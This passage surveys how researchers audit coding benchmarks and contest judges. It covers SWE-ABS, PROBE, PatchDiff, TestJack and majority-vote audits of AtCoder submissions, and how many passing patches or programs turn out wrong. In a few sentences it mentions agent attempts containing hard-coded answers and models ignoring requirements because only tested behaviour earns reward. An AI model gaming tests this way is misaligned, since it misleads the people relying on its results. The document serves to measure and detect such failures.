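Yu and colleagues then reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the top 30 agents on the public leaderboard at the end of 2025. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. Scores fell by 14.56 percentage points on average. The leading agent, TRAE with the Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The second-place agent, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, moved up to first with 65.4%.

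SWE-Bench Pro has harder tasks, but its tests were no better at catching wrong solutions. Yu and colleagues sampled 150 tasks that at least one agent had apparently solved, and the average score on them fell by 16.46 points.

Over two-thirds of the fall in the average score on SWE-bench Verified came from simply asking a strong model for more tests and showing it the gold patch. These initial tests, written before any slicing or mutation, lowered the score by 10.34 points. Tests for unexecuted lines brought the total fall to 11.30 points, and the mutation stage brought it to 14.56. Mutation therefore added more than three times as much as the search for unexecuted lines.

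The rejected patches also bear on the assumption that programmers write nearly correct programs. Yu and colleagues classified 100 of them by hand. In 47 the logic was wrong, and 35 were incomplete fixes. Only 14 had the sort of slip that operators imitate, such as a wrong type, a mishandled boundary or a count that was off by one. In one of the logic errors, a button in Django was supposed to depend on the user's permission to add records instead of the permission to change them, and the agent required both. (All of these patches had passed the developers' tests, which may already have caught many of the simpler slips.)

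Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where a new test wrongly required something specific to the gold patch. They corrected these tests before counting the 2,184 rejected patches. Excluding the 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

### PROBE, first called STING

Li and colleagues strengthened the same benchmark under stricter rules. They called their system STING in the first version of their paper and PROBE in the latest, which has the title *Probe to Generate*. PROBE gives GPT-5-mini a surviving mutant along with the gold patch and asks for tests that tell the two apart. It keeps a test only if the test meets three conditions:

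- The gold patch passes it.
- At least one surviving mutant fails it.
- The gold patch still passes after PROBE has rewritten it in ways that do not alter its behaviour, such as renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another.

The third condition removes tests that depend on how the developers happened to write their code. It cannot remove a test that requires the exact wording of an error message, because the rewritten patch prints the same message. To catch those, PROBE uses a language model to screen the tests for details specific to the gold patch. In the latest version, these last checks reduced 1,316 candidate tests to 1,014, across 211 tasks.

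At least one mutant survived the developers' tests on 385 of the 500 tasks, or 77%. This figure doesn't measure how often agents passed with wrong patches, because GPT-5-mini was trying to write mutants that would pass, and some of the survivors may be correct alternatives that the filters missed. PROBE had candidate tests for only 236 of the 385 tasks. On the rest, either the survivors were harmless or GPT-5-mini could not write a test that exposed them.

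Li and colleagues examined 77 of the 385 tasks to learn why the mutants had survived. On 43 of them, the developers' tests tried too few inputs. For example, a database fix had to pass on several security settings correctly, but the test tried only one. On 15 tasks, the tests did not run some of the code the fix affected. On 13, the tests ran the code but checked too little of the result. The other six depended on conditions that a clean test environment lacks, such as a password left over from an earlier session. Line coverage would clearly reveal the gap only in the 15 tasks with unexecuted code, about a fifth of the sample. This fits the small contribution of the coverage stage in SWE-ABS.

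The top ten agents with published patches lost between 4.2 and 9.0 percentage points under PROBE's tests, or 6.6 on average. The tests rejected 329 patches, roughly 8.5% of the about 3,850 that had passed originally, as implied by the agents' scores. Li and colleagues report that two of them inspected 66 of the rejections and found only one ambiguous case. Two further runs of the whole process rejected 353 and 312 patches, so the result does not vary much between runs.

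### Why the two audits reject such different shares

SWE-ABS rejected about 20% of accepted patches, and PROBE rejected about 8.5%. Eight agents appear in both studies, so the difference does not come from auditing different agents.

| Agent | Original score | Points lost under SWE-ABS | Points lost under PROBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 16.6 | 6.4 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 12.0 | 6.0 |
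| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 15.6 | 8.0 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 13.0 | 7.4 |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 14.6 | 7.4 |
| Warp | 75.8% (75.6% in PROBE's study) | 13.4 | 6.2 |
| TRAE | 75.2% | 17.2 | 9.0 |
| Harness AI | 74.8% | 14.4 | 7.0 |
| Average | 76.5% | 14.6 | 7.2 |

The same agents lost twice as many points under SWE-ABS as under PROBE. In both audits, TRAE lost the most and live-SWE-agent the least. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code had the second-largest loss under SWE-ABS but one of the smallest under PROBE.

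One likely reason is that SWE-ABS can keep a new test that has never killed a mutant, as long as the gold patch passes it. These tests produced most of its rejections. PROBE discards any test that does not kill a surviving mutant. It added no tests to 289 of the 500 tasks, so it could not reject any patch on them.

SWE-ABS may also reject more correct patches. Leaving out the 53 tasks with overly specific tests lowers its average loss from 14.56 points to 11.22, which would close a little under half of the gap. Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. On one Django task, the new tests rejected 25 patches that failed when the database password was a number, because the patches did not convert it to text before passing it on. The gold patch does convert it, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, asks only for a different way of passing the password. Whether those 25 patches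 are wrong depends on whether Django should accept a numeric password.

The choice of model probably also matters, since SWE-ABS used GPT-5 and PROBE used the smaller GPT-5-mini. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the open model GLM-4.7 on 50 tasks, the average loss fell from 19.40 points to 15.93. This change is noticeable but much smaller than the gap between the two systems.

UTBoost, an earlier system that two of the SWE-ABS researchers and others published in 2025, had different rejection rates in two evaluations. It has a language model write extra tests from the issue and the surrounding code, and relies on agents' patches to reveal where the original tests are weak. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the 11,041 patches, or about 1%. Li and colleagues ran UTBoost again with GPT-5-mini, and the resulting tests rejected 129 patches from the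 top ten agents alone, or about 3.4%.

Only 14 of those 129 patches were among the 329 that PROBE rejected. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging the animals in one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. The same calculation here gives 129 × 329 / 14, or about 3,030 wrong patches out of the roughly 3,850 that had passed. That is nearly four in five, which is hard to believe. The calculation assumes that the two sets of rejections are independent and that every rejected patch is wrong. More probably, the two systems check for faults in different places, or some of their rejections are mistakes. The counts are consistent with either explanation, so someone has to examine the disputed patches one at a time.

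## Comparing contest submissions with other accepted solutions

Disputes about a contest program are easier to settle than those about a repository patch. The problem statement usually allows exactly one correct output for each input, and hundreds of people may have submitted accepted solutions. An auditor can use differential testing with many reference solutions instead of one, running them all on a new input to see which ones disagree.

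For example, one AtCoder problem is to find the length of the longest substring that appears twice in a string without overlap. For "aa" the answer is 1, because "a" appears twice, but one accepted submission prints 0. It compares the string with itself in a table, handles the table's first row separately, and doesn't record the matches it finds there. In a long string, another row almost always has a match at least as long, so the mistake rarely changes the output. Xie and colleagues exposed it by testing the submission on "aa".

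### From a disagreement to a finding

If two programs print different outputs for such a problem, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. Xie and colleagues use a chain of checks to turn it into a finding against a particular submission:

1. A generator, or a coding agent writing by hand, supplies an input, such as the string "aa" with its length, 2.
2. An input validator confirms that the input is legal. A language model writes the validator from the problem statement alone.
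3. Several accepted solutions by different people run on the input, and the output that most of them print becomes the expected output.
4. If anything casts doubt on the expected output, a brute-force solution can settle the matter. For the string problem, it would compare every piece of the string with every other piece. That would take far too long on the longest strings in the contest, but the program is so simple that it is hard to get wrong, and it handles "aa" instantly.
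5. The submission runs again on the same input and a fixed machine, and has to fail in the same way.

Without a validator, the comparison can include invalid inputs, where a disagreement doesn't show that either program is wrong. Suppose an input gives the length as 3 and the string as "aa". A program that uses the stated length and one that measures the string may print different answers, and both programs may be correct, because the problem statement rules out this input. Whoever writes the validator should not see the inputs it will check, because it would be easy to read the rules loosely and accept a promising input.

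When a grader relies on one accepted solution and that solution has a bug, correct submissions look wrong wherever the bug changes the output, and submissions with the same bug look correct. Xie and colleagues rescored their 589 confirmed findings from one agent using reference solutions. They recovered 92.5% of the findings with one reference solution and all of them with three.

The rerun matters because some programs behave differently from run to run. A C++ program that reads a variable before giving it a value uses whatever happens to be in memory. Results can also depend on the machine. AtCoder puts no separate limit on the stack, the memory that holds nested function calls, but macOS does, so a correct program with deep recursion can crash on a Mac. Xie and colleagues judged everything on one Linux machine. They also left slow programs out of their findings, because timings depend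 on the processor and nobody can now tell whether the problem's author meant to reject a particular slow solution.

### Earlier audits by majority vote

Liu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Who Judges the Judge*, examined 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 contest problems. They found wrong solutions to 43.4% of the problems and 3,440 bugs in total, about one for every 157 accepted solutions. Line coverage was a poor indicator of missed bugs, since the official tests had run every line of 88.2% of the wrong solutions. For 32.5% of the wrong solutions, the tests also had a perfect mutation score. This is possible because a program that omits a special case has no code for that case to run or mutate.

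The same team describes its method in *TrickyBugs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that grew out of the audit and now holds 3,043 wrong programs from 324 AtCoder problems. For each problem, the researchers wrote a random input generator by hand, made 100 legal inputs, and ran every accepted program on them. They took the most common output as correct. This only works if each input has one correct output, so they set aside 48 problems that allow several. More than 95% of programs agreed on 80.0% to 89.7% of the inputs that exposed bugs, depending on the programming language, and the researchers checked the remaining inputs by hand. For the 2024 version, they also removed some C++ programs whose failures came from uninitialized variables.

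The number of wrong programs found stopped rising after about 95 inputs per problem. This is probably because uniform random inputs seldom trigger rare faults, not because all the bugs had been found.

A majority vote is very reliable if programs fail independently, but they don't. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. In 1984 the researchers ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. Yet on some inputs, eight of the 27 failed together. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs,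 independent failures would have produced an input like that with a probability of only about

C(27, 8) × 0.01^8 × 0.99^19 ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10,

which gives a chance of about one in 5,000 of seeing it even once in a million tests. Knight and Leveson had suspected as much, because people tend to make the same mistakes at the same difficult points, such as boundary conditions. (Programs that fail on the same input need not print the same wrong answer, and a vote goes wrong only if enough of them do.)

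Another reason accepted contest solutions can fail on the same inputs is that they have all passed the same official tests, so any bugs they still have are ones those tests miss.

### An audit by coding agents

Xie and colleagues took 106 AtCoder problems of medium difficulty, each with a single correct output. For each problem they collected the first 200 accepted C++ submissions, or all of them if there were fewer, for a total of 20,375. They then ran these submissions on the tests that the five coding agents had written for the earlier comparison with random inputs. The agents had seen only the problem statement and one accepted solution, so they could not tailor an input to any particular program. Xie and colleagues set the expected outputs by majority vote among eight accepted solutions per problem. These included the solution the agents had seen, but it could not form a majority by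 itself.

The most detailed account is of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4. Its tests initially failed 746 submissions that had passed the official tests.

| Reason for removing submissions | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | | 746 |
| The official tests did catch them on a rerun, by exceeding the time limit | 10 | 736 |
| The failure varied or did not recur | 7 | 729 |
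| A wider vote of accepted submissions supported their output | 125 | 604 |
| The outputs differed only by floating-point rounding | 15 | 589 |

The 589 that remained are 2.9% of the audited submissions. Of these, 545 print a wrong answer and 44 crash.

The wider vote made by far the largest correction. Xie and colleagues compared each disputed output with the outputs of 80 accepted submissions, and withdrew the finding if a majority matched the submission that had failed. Of the 125 withdrawals, 123 came from a single problem, where the eight reference solutions agreed on one output but the full pool of 200 accepted submissions contradicted them. If the audit had relied on the eight reference solutions alone, it would have reported 3.6% instead of 2.9%, and a sixth of its findings would have been false alarms from that problem.

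Xie and colleagues conclude that eight reference solutions are more than the audit needs, because three recover every confirmed finding. But they tested this only on findings that survived the corrections, so the test cannot show how many votes are needed to avoid false alarms. Eight were too few for the 123. The wider vote would also wrongly clear submissions if most of the 200 shared a bug, though this would only make the final count too low.

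As another check, Xie and colleagues had a language model write a new solver for each problem without access to the expected outputs, then compared the results. In the final tally, no solver contradicted an expected output, but agreement alone would not have been enough. For one problem, the new solver relied on the same misreading of the statement as the submissions, and it took brute force to show that they were all wrong.

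The 589 submissions come from 74 of the 106 problems, and grouping near-identical source code leaves 578 groups, so few of them are copies of the same bad program. The audit covered only about the earliest 8.9% of accepted C++ submissions to these problems, which is not a random sample of AtCoder's submissions, so the rate for the whole site could be higher or lower.

### Five agents find more than one

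Xie and colleagues ran the same kind of checks on the other four agents' findings. Together, the five agents exposed 906 wrong submissions, or 4.4% of the sample. The last column of the table shows how each agent's tests did in the earlier comparison, on submissions that AtCoder had rejected.

| Agent and model | Confirmed wrong among accepted submissions | Share of the 906 | Known wrong submissions caught |
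|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 597 | 65.9% | 93.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 589 | 65.0% | 93.0% |
| Antigravity, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 576 | 63.6% | 93.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 528 | 58.3% | 91.9% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 514 | 56.7% | 92.2% |

The best agent confirmed 597 of the 906 wrong submissions that the five agents found together, so each agent missed at least a third of them. Every agent caught more than nine in ten of the known bugs, so results on those bugs don't reveal this gap. The known bugs are easier to catch because they had already failed the official tests.

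The total is also a lower bound. Codex confirmed 589 wrong submissions, the other four agents together confirmed 776, and 459 were in both groups. The tag-and-recapture calculation from the previous section gives 589 × 776 / 459, or about 1,000 wrong submissions in the sample. This estimate is believable, unlike the one for repository patches, but it is probably too low because the agents are likely to miss many of the same difficult bugs.

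Finding a failing input is hard even for an auditor who can read the faulty program. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,046 submissions to the contest site UOJ that had passed the standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. Arbiter, which they trained for the task, wrote a legal failing input for 50.7% of the submissions, and the best model in the comparison did so for 77.0%. A failed search is therefore fairly weak evidence that a program is correct. Deng and colleagues also report two cases in which a legal failing input overturned an official acceptance.

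Reading every submission also takes more work than writing one set of tests per problem. The agents in the AtCoder audit whose times Xie and colleagues could measure typically took about 6 to 23 minutes per problem, and the resulting tests then ran on every submission to that problem.

### Illegal inputs and the human check

Xie and colleagues kept 906 candidates and discarded another 1,094 because only invalid inputs made them fail. Without validators, the audit could have reported more than twice as many wrong submissions. None of the discarded candidates came from Codex.

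The agents wrote few illegal inputs. When Xie and colleagues checked the tests they had used on the known bugs, 0.08% to 3.79% of the inputs were illegal, depending on the agent. But a single illegal input can make dozens of correct programs disagree with the reference solutions, so even a small share can produce many false findings.

The result therefore depends heavily on the validators, because one that is too lax creates false findings, while one that is too strict only misses real ones. Each validator had to reject an empty input and accept all of the problem's official inputs, a more demanding check than the sample inputs used for CodeContests+. These checks mostly guard against strictness. To test for laxity, Xie and colleagues had a model from a different family write invalid inputs without seeing the validators. The validators rejected all 354 inputs with a broken format and all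 62 that had the right format but broke a rule, such as a tree containing a loop. With only 62 of these harder inputs, the true rate at which the validators wrongly accept them could still be as high as about 5%.

One of the researchers also examined 203 of the 906 findings by hand and overturned none. Of these, 202 were a random sample spread across the problems. The other was the only finding that the newly written solvers had not confirmed, because its solver gave no usable output. Since the random sample contained no errors, the share of false findings is below 1.87% with 95% confidence, or at most about 17 of the 906. An outside reviewer would have made this check more convincing, but other people can examine the failing input that comes with each finding.

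### Agents compared with the official tests

The official test suites were still the best single method of detecting the known bugs, at 93.6%. Codex's tests missed 1,136 submissions that the official tests caught.

The official tests were not credited with catching 6.4% of the submissions they had once rejected. About nine-tenths of these were programs that exceeded the time limit, which Xie and colleagues did not count as a catch for any test suite. The other 154 submissions no longer failed the official tests on the new machine. Excluding these 154 widens the largest gap between an agent and the official tests from 1.7 to 2.1 percentage points.

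This comparison favours the official tests, because a submission entered the pool only if the site had rejected it. The audit of accepted submissions has the opposite bias, since it can count only the official tests' mistakes. Together, the comparisons show that each set of tests catches bugs the other misses, so it makes sense to run both when both are available. Neither comparison shows how the two sets would perform on programs that neither had already judged.

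### Fresh problems without official tests

AtCoder's problems are old enough that they could have been in the training data of the agents' models. Xie and colleagues therefore also used 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026, after the stated training cutoff of Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agent in this experiment. Codeforces publishes only sample tests for these problems. Various language models had made 1,964 attempts at them, and 596 passed the samples. Xie and colleagues confirmed that 63 of those 596 were wrong for reasons other than speed.

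With up to 50 inputs per problem, the agent's tests caught 95.2% of the 63 wrong programs. A reproduction of the CodeContests+ method caught 80.9%, a method modelled on EvalPlus caught 71.1%, and random inputs caught 45.3%. A program was included only if at least one of the methods had exposed it, so the figures can be used to rank the methods but not to estimate the share of all wrong programs each would catch. The agent's lead over the CodeContests+ reproduction is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 33.1 percentage points.

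Luck may also have affected the results. In a separate comparison on a different set of wrong programs, Xie and colleagues ran the CodeContests+ method four times with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it caught between 15.8% and 67.7% of them. An agent using the same model caught 90.3%. A single request to the model, which could not run anything and revise, caught 66.5% on average. Mixing the inputs from four such requests raised this to 79.0% without using more inputs. The agent's advantage over the mixture was within the margin of error, so some of its lead may come from more varied inputs.

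On Codeforces, the expected outputs came from only three accepted human solutions. To check them, Xie and colleagues ran the language models' programs that had passed the sample tests on 1,795 of the agent's inputs. For 15 inputs, some other output was more common among these programs than the expected one. Brute force showed that the human solutions were right on 13 of these inputs, all from one problem. The other two were too large for brute force, but Xie and colleagues concluded by reasoning about the problem that the human solutions were right there too. On AtCoder, they had trusted the larger group of agreeing programs over eight reference solutions, but here the programs in the larger group shared the same mistake.

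## Comparing repository patches with the developers' own fix

For a repository task, the auditor usually has only one reference solution, the gold patch, so they can't find the right output by taking a majority vote among many accepted programs. The issue text also leaves much of the program's behaviour unspecified. For example, users of the plotting library Matplotlib once reported an error when saving certain figures with Python's `pickle` module. The canvas, the object that displays the figure, caused the error. One agent's patch removed the canvas before saving and left it empty after loading, which is common practice. The developers' fix also kept the canvas out of the saved data but made it available again after loading. The two patches give different results in a test that loads a figure and uses its canvas. But the users asked only for saving to work, so the auditor can't decide from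 the issue whether the agent's patch is wrong.

### Which differences count as errors

The first section described three nested sets: what the tests check, what the task requires and what the gold patch does. A patch that passes the tests agrees with the gold patch on the innermost set, so the two can differ only in behaviour the tests don't check. Yao and colleagues divide this untested behaviour into what the task description states, what it implies and what is incidental. They split the implied behaviour by whether a reader could have worked it out.

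| Behaviour that the tests leave unchecked | Example | Is a patch that differs wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| The description states it | The program must add a column to its database | Yes |
| The description implies it, and a reader could infer it | An existing safety check must keep working | Yes |
| The developers intended it, but a reader could not infer it | A counter returns to zero just before the program reports it | No, the description is at fault |
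| It is an incidental feature of the gold patch | The exact wording of an error message | No |

The line between the two middle rows is the hardest to draw, because developers leave out what they expect everyone to know. Whether a reader can fill that gap depends on the reader as well as the text.

The nesting can also fail. Tests sometimes check for more than the task requires, as the `copy` test in the first section did. The grader then rejects correct patches, and an audit of passing patches misses them. The gold patch may also lack something the task requires. It then fails a sound test, and the auditor discards the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired edition of SWE-Bench Pro, lists defects of this kind, including unstated test requirements and contradictions between instructions and tests.

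### An early audit by hand

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read the successful patches of one agent, SWE-agent running GPT-4, and compared them with the developers' changes. They considered 31.08% of the passing patches suspicious because the tests were too weak to verify them. Removing the problem cases lowered the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%.

Much of that fall came from removing cases of solution leakage, where the issue or its comments gave away the fix, rather than from removing wrong patches. Leakage makes the score a poor measure of the agent's ability, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that only weak tests let a wrong patch pass. A later thesis, *SWE-Bench+* by Aleithan (2025), gives revised figures of 33.47% for leakage and 24.70% for weak tests, and a corrected score of 4.58%. Removing only the patches with weak tests would have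 left a score of about 9.4%.

The share of suspicious patches fell by a fifth between the two versions, which suggests that verdicts from reading patches depend a good deal on the criteria. Each new agent also requires a new round of reading, and reading is slow. *UTBoost* gives this as the reason the audit covered only one agent.

### PatchDiff

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 patches by three agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands) that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They gave the reader a failing test to start from.

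Wang, Pradel and Liu first ran all the existing test files in each repository, whereas the benchmark runs only those that the developers changed along with their fix. They ignored tests of coding style, and reran the relevant tests 20 times on the gold patch to exclude unstable ones. They found that 68 of the patches, or 7.8%, failed a test that the gold patch passed. One Django patch, for example, wrote session data in an old format that the existing decoder for that format apparently could not read. These rejections are fairly reliable, because the developers wrote the tests to protect behaviour they wanted to keep.

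To find differences that no existing test reveals, the researchers built PatchDiff. For each patch, it works as follows:

1. It skips the patch if the code is identical to the gold patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the repository's tests on both versions and records which functions call which. From these records it picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code by the shortest routes. Developers usually have definite expectations about such functions.
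3. For each function, it gives GPT-4o-mini both patches, the relevant code and examples of the calls. The model writes ten test files, each of which should pass on one version and fail on the other.
4. If a file does not separate the versions and some of its tests fail on both, the model gets two chances to repair it so that it passes on the gold patch.
5. It discards tests that exercise other functions, then runs the rest 20 times on each version. A test stays if it passes every time on one version and fails at least once on the other.

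PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, compared these results with those of the developers' tests. Both checks flagged 45 patches, the developers' tests alone flagged 23, PatchDiff alone flagged 215, and neither flagged the remaining 594. All 68 patches that failed the developers' tests must behave differently from the gold patch, yet PatchDiff detected a difference in only 45 of them, so it probably missed differences among the 594 as well.

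A patch can differ from the developers' fix without being wrong, so the researchers reviewed a sample of 77 of the 260 patches by hand, comparing each with the issue, the developers' patch and all the test results.

| Verdict | Patches | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 | 11 broke existing behaviour, 6 fixed the issue only in part, 3 made harmful changes unrelated to the issue, 2 had plain coding errors |
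| Correct | 4 | In 2 cases the gold patch had changed something irrelevant, and in 2 the test used illegal inputs |
| Uncertain | 51 | The issue does not settle which behaviour is right |

One of the incorrect patches was for the algebra library SymPy, which rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When its `evaluate` setting was off, it also rejected ordinary points. The agent's patch fixed this by skipping the check whenever the setting was off. When PatchDiff's test tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate, the gold patch rejected it and the agent's patch accepted it. The issue doesn't state that the check should keep working, but any reader could infer it.

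The agents erred more often by doing too much than too little. In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from a change the agent made that was not in the gold patch. In four, it came from a change the agent left out.

### What the uncertain patches do to the error rate

Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 11% of the 877 passing patches are incorrect, which would inflate the agents' scores by about six percentage points. They found 22 of the 77 sampled patches incorrect and assume the same rate for all 260, which gives about 74 incorrect patches. To these they add the 23 that only the developers' tests had caught. The estimate counts all 51 uncertain patches as correct, and counting them differently gives very different results.

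| Treatment of the 51 uncertain patches | Estimated number of incorrect patches |
|---|---|
| All are correct | 97 (11%) |
| They are wrong as often as the 26 decided ones | 243 (28%) |
| All are wrong | About 270 (31%) |

The middle row is a poor compromise because the decided cases probably contain too many wrong patches. It is easier to show that a patch is wrong, which takes one violated requirement, than to show that it is right, which means ruling out every possible violation. Reading all 260 patches would remove the sampling error of two or three percentage points either way, but it would hardly narrow the range between 11% and 31%, because the missing information is what the developers wanted, and further reading of the same issues would not reveal that.

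Other people might decide some of these cases differently. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches from older repair programs, with five judgements per patch. All five judgements agreed for only 62% of the patches.

Some audits report undecided patches separately. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) has an "undetermined" group, which includes 172 patches that two families of language models both labeled wrong but that had no failing test.

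### TestJack

TestJack, the system that Yao and colleagues built, tries to settle automatically what PatchDiff left to people. PatchDiff looks for any difference from the gold patch and asks afterwards whether it matters. TestJack starts from the requirements in the task description and uses the gold patch only to confirm that a new test expects the right result. For each passing attempt, an audit agent running GPT-5.5 goes through these steps:

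1. It sets up three copies of the repository: one with the attempt's patch, one with the gold patch and one with neither. Any benchmark test that passes on the copy with neither patch is no evidence that the attempt solved the task.
2. It breaks the task description into a checklist of requirements that it can test one by one. For each, it records whether the benchmark's tests cover it and whether the attempt seems to meet it.
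3. It looks for new code that no test runs, for tricks such as hard-coded answers, and for mutants that survive the benchmark's tests.
4. For every suspected fault, it writes a test of the requirement concerned. The test must fail on the attempt and pass on the gold patch.
5. A second agent reviews each test with the task description as its only authority on what the program should do, and marks the test as valid, questionable or invalid.

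TestJack refutes the attempt if it fails at least one valid test, which then serves as the witness test.

The most convincing example of the procedure is a task from the music server Navidrome. The task description required a new database column to record each album's image files. The benchmark's only graded test checked that a folder scan found `cover.jpg`. An attempt by GPT-5.6 collected the file names but never created the column, so the program had nowhere to store them. TestJack's witness test ran the program's own database update and checked for the column. Some of the repository's existing tests also failed on this attempt, but the benchmark did not run them.

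Yao and colleagues applied the audit to passing attempts by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share refuted | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
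| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| Total | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The overall figure of 34.4% mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied four-fifths of the refutations. On SWE-bench Verified, TestJack refuted 7.6% of passing attempts, while PROBE rejected roughly 8.5% and SWE-ABS 20%, though the three audits covered different agents.

DeepSWE's high rate is likely due in part to the number of requirements in each task, even though its builders wrote the tasks and tests from scratch to avoid the weak tests that other benchmarks inherit from developers. TestJack's instructions tell the audit agent to expect 15 to 60 testable requirements per task, and a single violation refutes the whole attempt. If an attempt had an independent 1% chance of violating each of 40 requirements, it would have a 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%, chance of violating at least one. With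 five requirements, the chance would be 5%. A high rate may therefore mean that many attempts are nearly right, so a "refuted" patch is not necessarily useless.

### How much depends on reading the task description

A test that passes on the gold patch proves that the patch has the tested behaviour, but not that the task requires it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their verdict on what the task requires is only as reliable as the language models' reading of the description, and they report no comparison with human judgements. In the PatchDiff study, two people who were shown a failing test could not decide two-thirds of the cases. DeepSWE's descriptions are more detailed than most issues, so fewer of its cases should be unclear, but nobody has measured how many.

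Even one of the cases that Yao and colleagues present in detail is debatable. In the book catalogue Open Library, a function had to move readers' notes from one record to another, keep any notes that conflicted, and report the number of failures. The benchmark's test had only one conflict. The attempted patch cancelled the whole move whenever it met a conflict and always reported one failure. TestJack refuted it with three tests: one with several conflicts, one with a conflict and a note that could move, and one that directly called a helper function that still deleted conflicting notes. Yao and colleagues concede that the description could be read as allowing the whole move to be cancelled, because it mentions "one failure" and asks for notes to stay unchanged in a conflict. They base their verdict on the second test and the helper function. But if cancelling the whole move is allowed, the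 patch's behaviour in the second test isn't an error either, which leaves only the helper function.

TestJack uses the audited models as a sample of readers to judge requirements that the description only implies. If most of the models with passing attempts fail to meet such a requirement, TestJack classes it as ambiguous and does not count it against them. In the terminal library Textual, for example, a new flag was supposed to show whether a window was following its latest entries. The description does not specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 audited attempts set it to true for a window already at the end, while the gold patch set it to false, so TestJack classes the requirement as ambiguous.

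The rule can easily accept wrong patches, because models may misread a clear requirement in the same way, or ignore it because they have learned that only tested behaviour earns a reward. It can also reject a reasonable minority reading when most models happen to guess what the developers intended. On SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, the rule has little evidence to draw on, since all the attempts came from one model. Yao and colleagues give its results only for a cheaper version of TestJack, where it found ambiguous requirements in 34 of 128 tasks.

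If a quarter of the refutations were based on misreadings, the corrected score would be 37.6% instead of 33.2%, and if half were, it would be 41.9%. Any faults that the audit missed would lower the score.

### Sharing witness tests between attempts

The version that uses less compute relies on different attempts at a task often having the same fault. An agent first compares the task description with the existing tests and writes tests for requirements they leave out. TestJack runs these on every passing attempt, then audits one randomly chosen survivor in full. It runs any witness test from that audit on all the other survivors. The cycle repeats up to three times per task.

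One DeepSWE task was to add a new cookie store to the web library HTTPX, and 42 attempts had passed its tests. Nine new tests came from reading the task description, and two of them together rejected 11 attempts. Nine of those 11 crashed if a program supplied the store for a single request rather than while setting up the connection. Full audits of three of the remaining attempts produced four witness tests, which rejected 13 more. One of these tests came from an attempt that sent secure cookies over encrypted WebSocket connections as well as HTTPS. The description allows only HTTPS, though a programmer might well have read that rule less literally.

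Yao and colleagues ran this version on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. It rejected 72.4% of the attempts that the full audit had rejected, at 15.4% of the cost (about $4,000 instead of $26,000). But it rejected 1,863 of the 2,931 attempts overall (63.6%), while the full audit rejected only 1,265 (43.2%). Rejecting that many attempts at random would have caught 63.6% of the full audit's rejections, so 72.4% is not much better than chance. The full audit had rejected 49.2% of the attempts that the cheaper version rejected, compared with the 43.2% expected from random rejection. SWE-ABS, which writes its tests without seeing any attempt, rejected only 8.5% of the same attempts, and the full audit had rejected about half of those.

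The full audit finds that 43% of these attempts are wrong and the cheaper version finds 64%, although both use the same model, descriptions and gold patches. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to ambiguous descriptions. A test that settles an open question in the gold patch's favour does limited damage when it applies to one attempt, but the cheaper version runs it on every attempt at the task, and the reviewer does not reconsider it each time. The full audit may also have missed real faults, because it makes at most three rounds of tests for each attempt. Without human verdicts on a sample, we cannot tell how many of the roughly 950 extra rejections are mistakes and how many reflect faults that the full audit missed.

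## Keeping new tests from rejecting correct programs

A program has to pass every test in a suite, so one faulty test is enough to reject correct programs. In the first section's example, the grader rejected 30 of 600 correct submissions and accepted 80 of 400 wrong ones. Suppose an auditor adds 20 tests that together catch all 80 wrong submissions, but each new test also rejects 1% of correct submissions. If those rejections are independent, a correct submission has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of failing at least one new test. The larger suite then rejects about 104 of the 570 correct submissions that used to pass, as well as the original 30. It makes about 134 mistakes, compared with 110 before, and an auditor who trusted it would report that 28% of the submissions the original grader accepted are wrong, when the true share is 12.3%.

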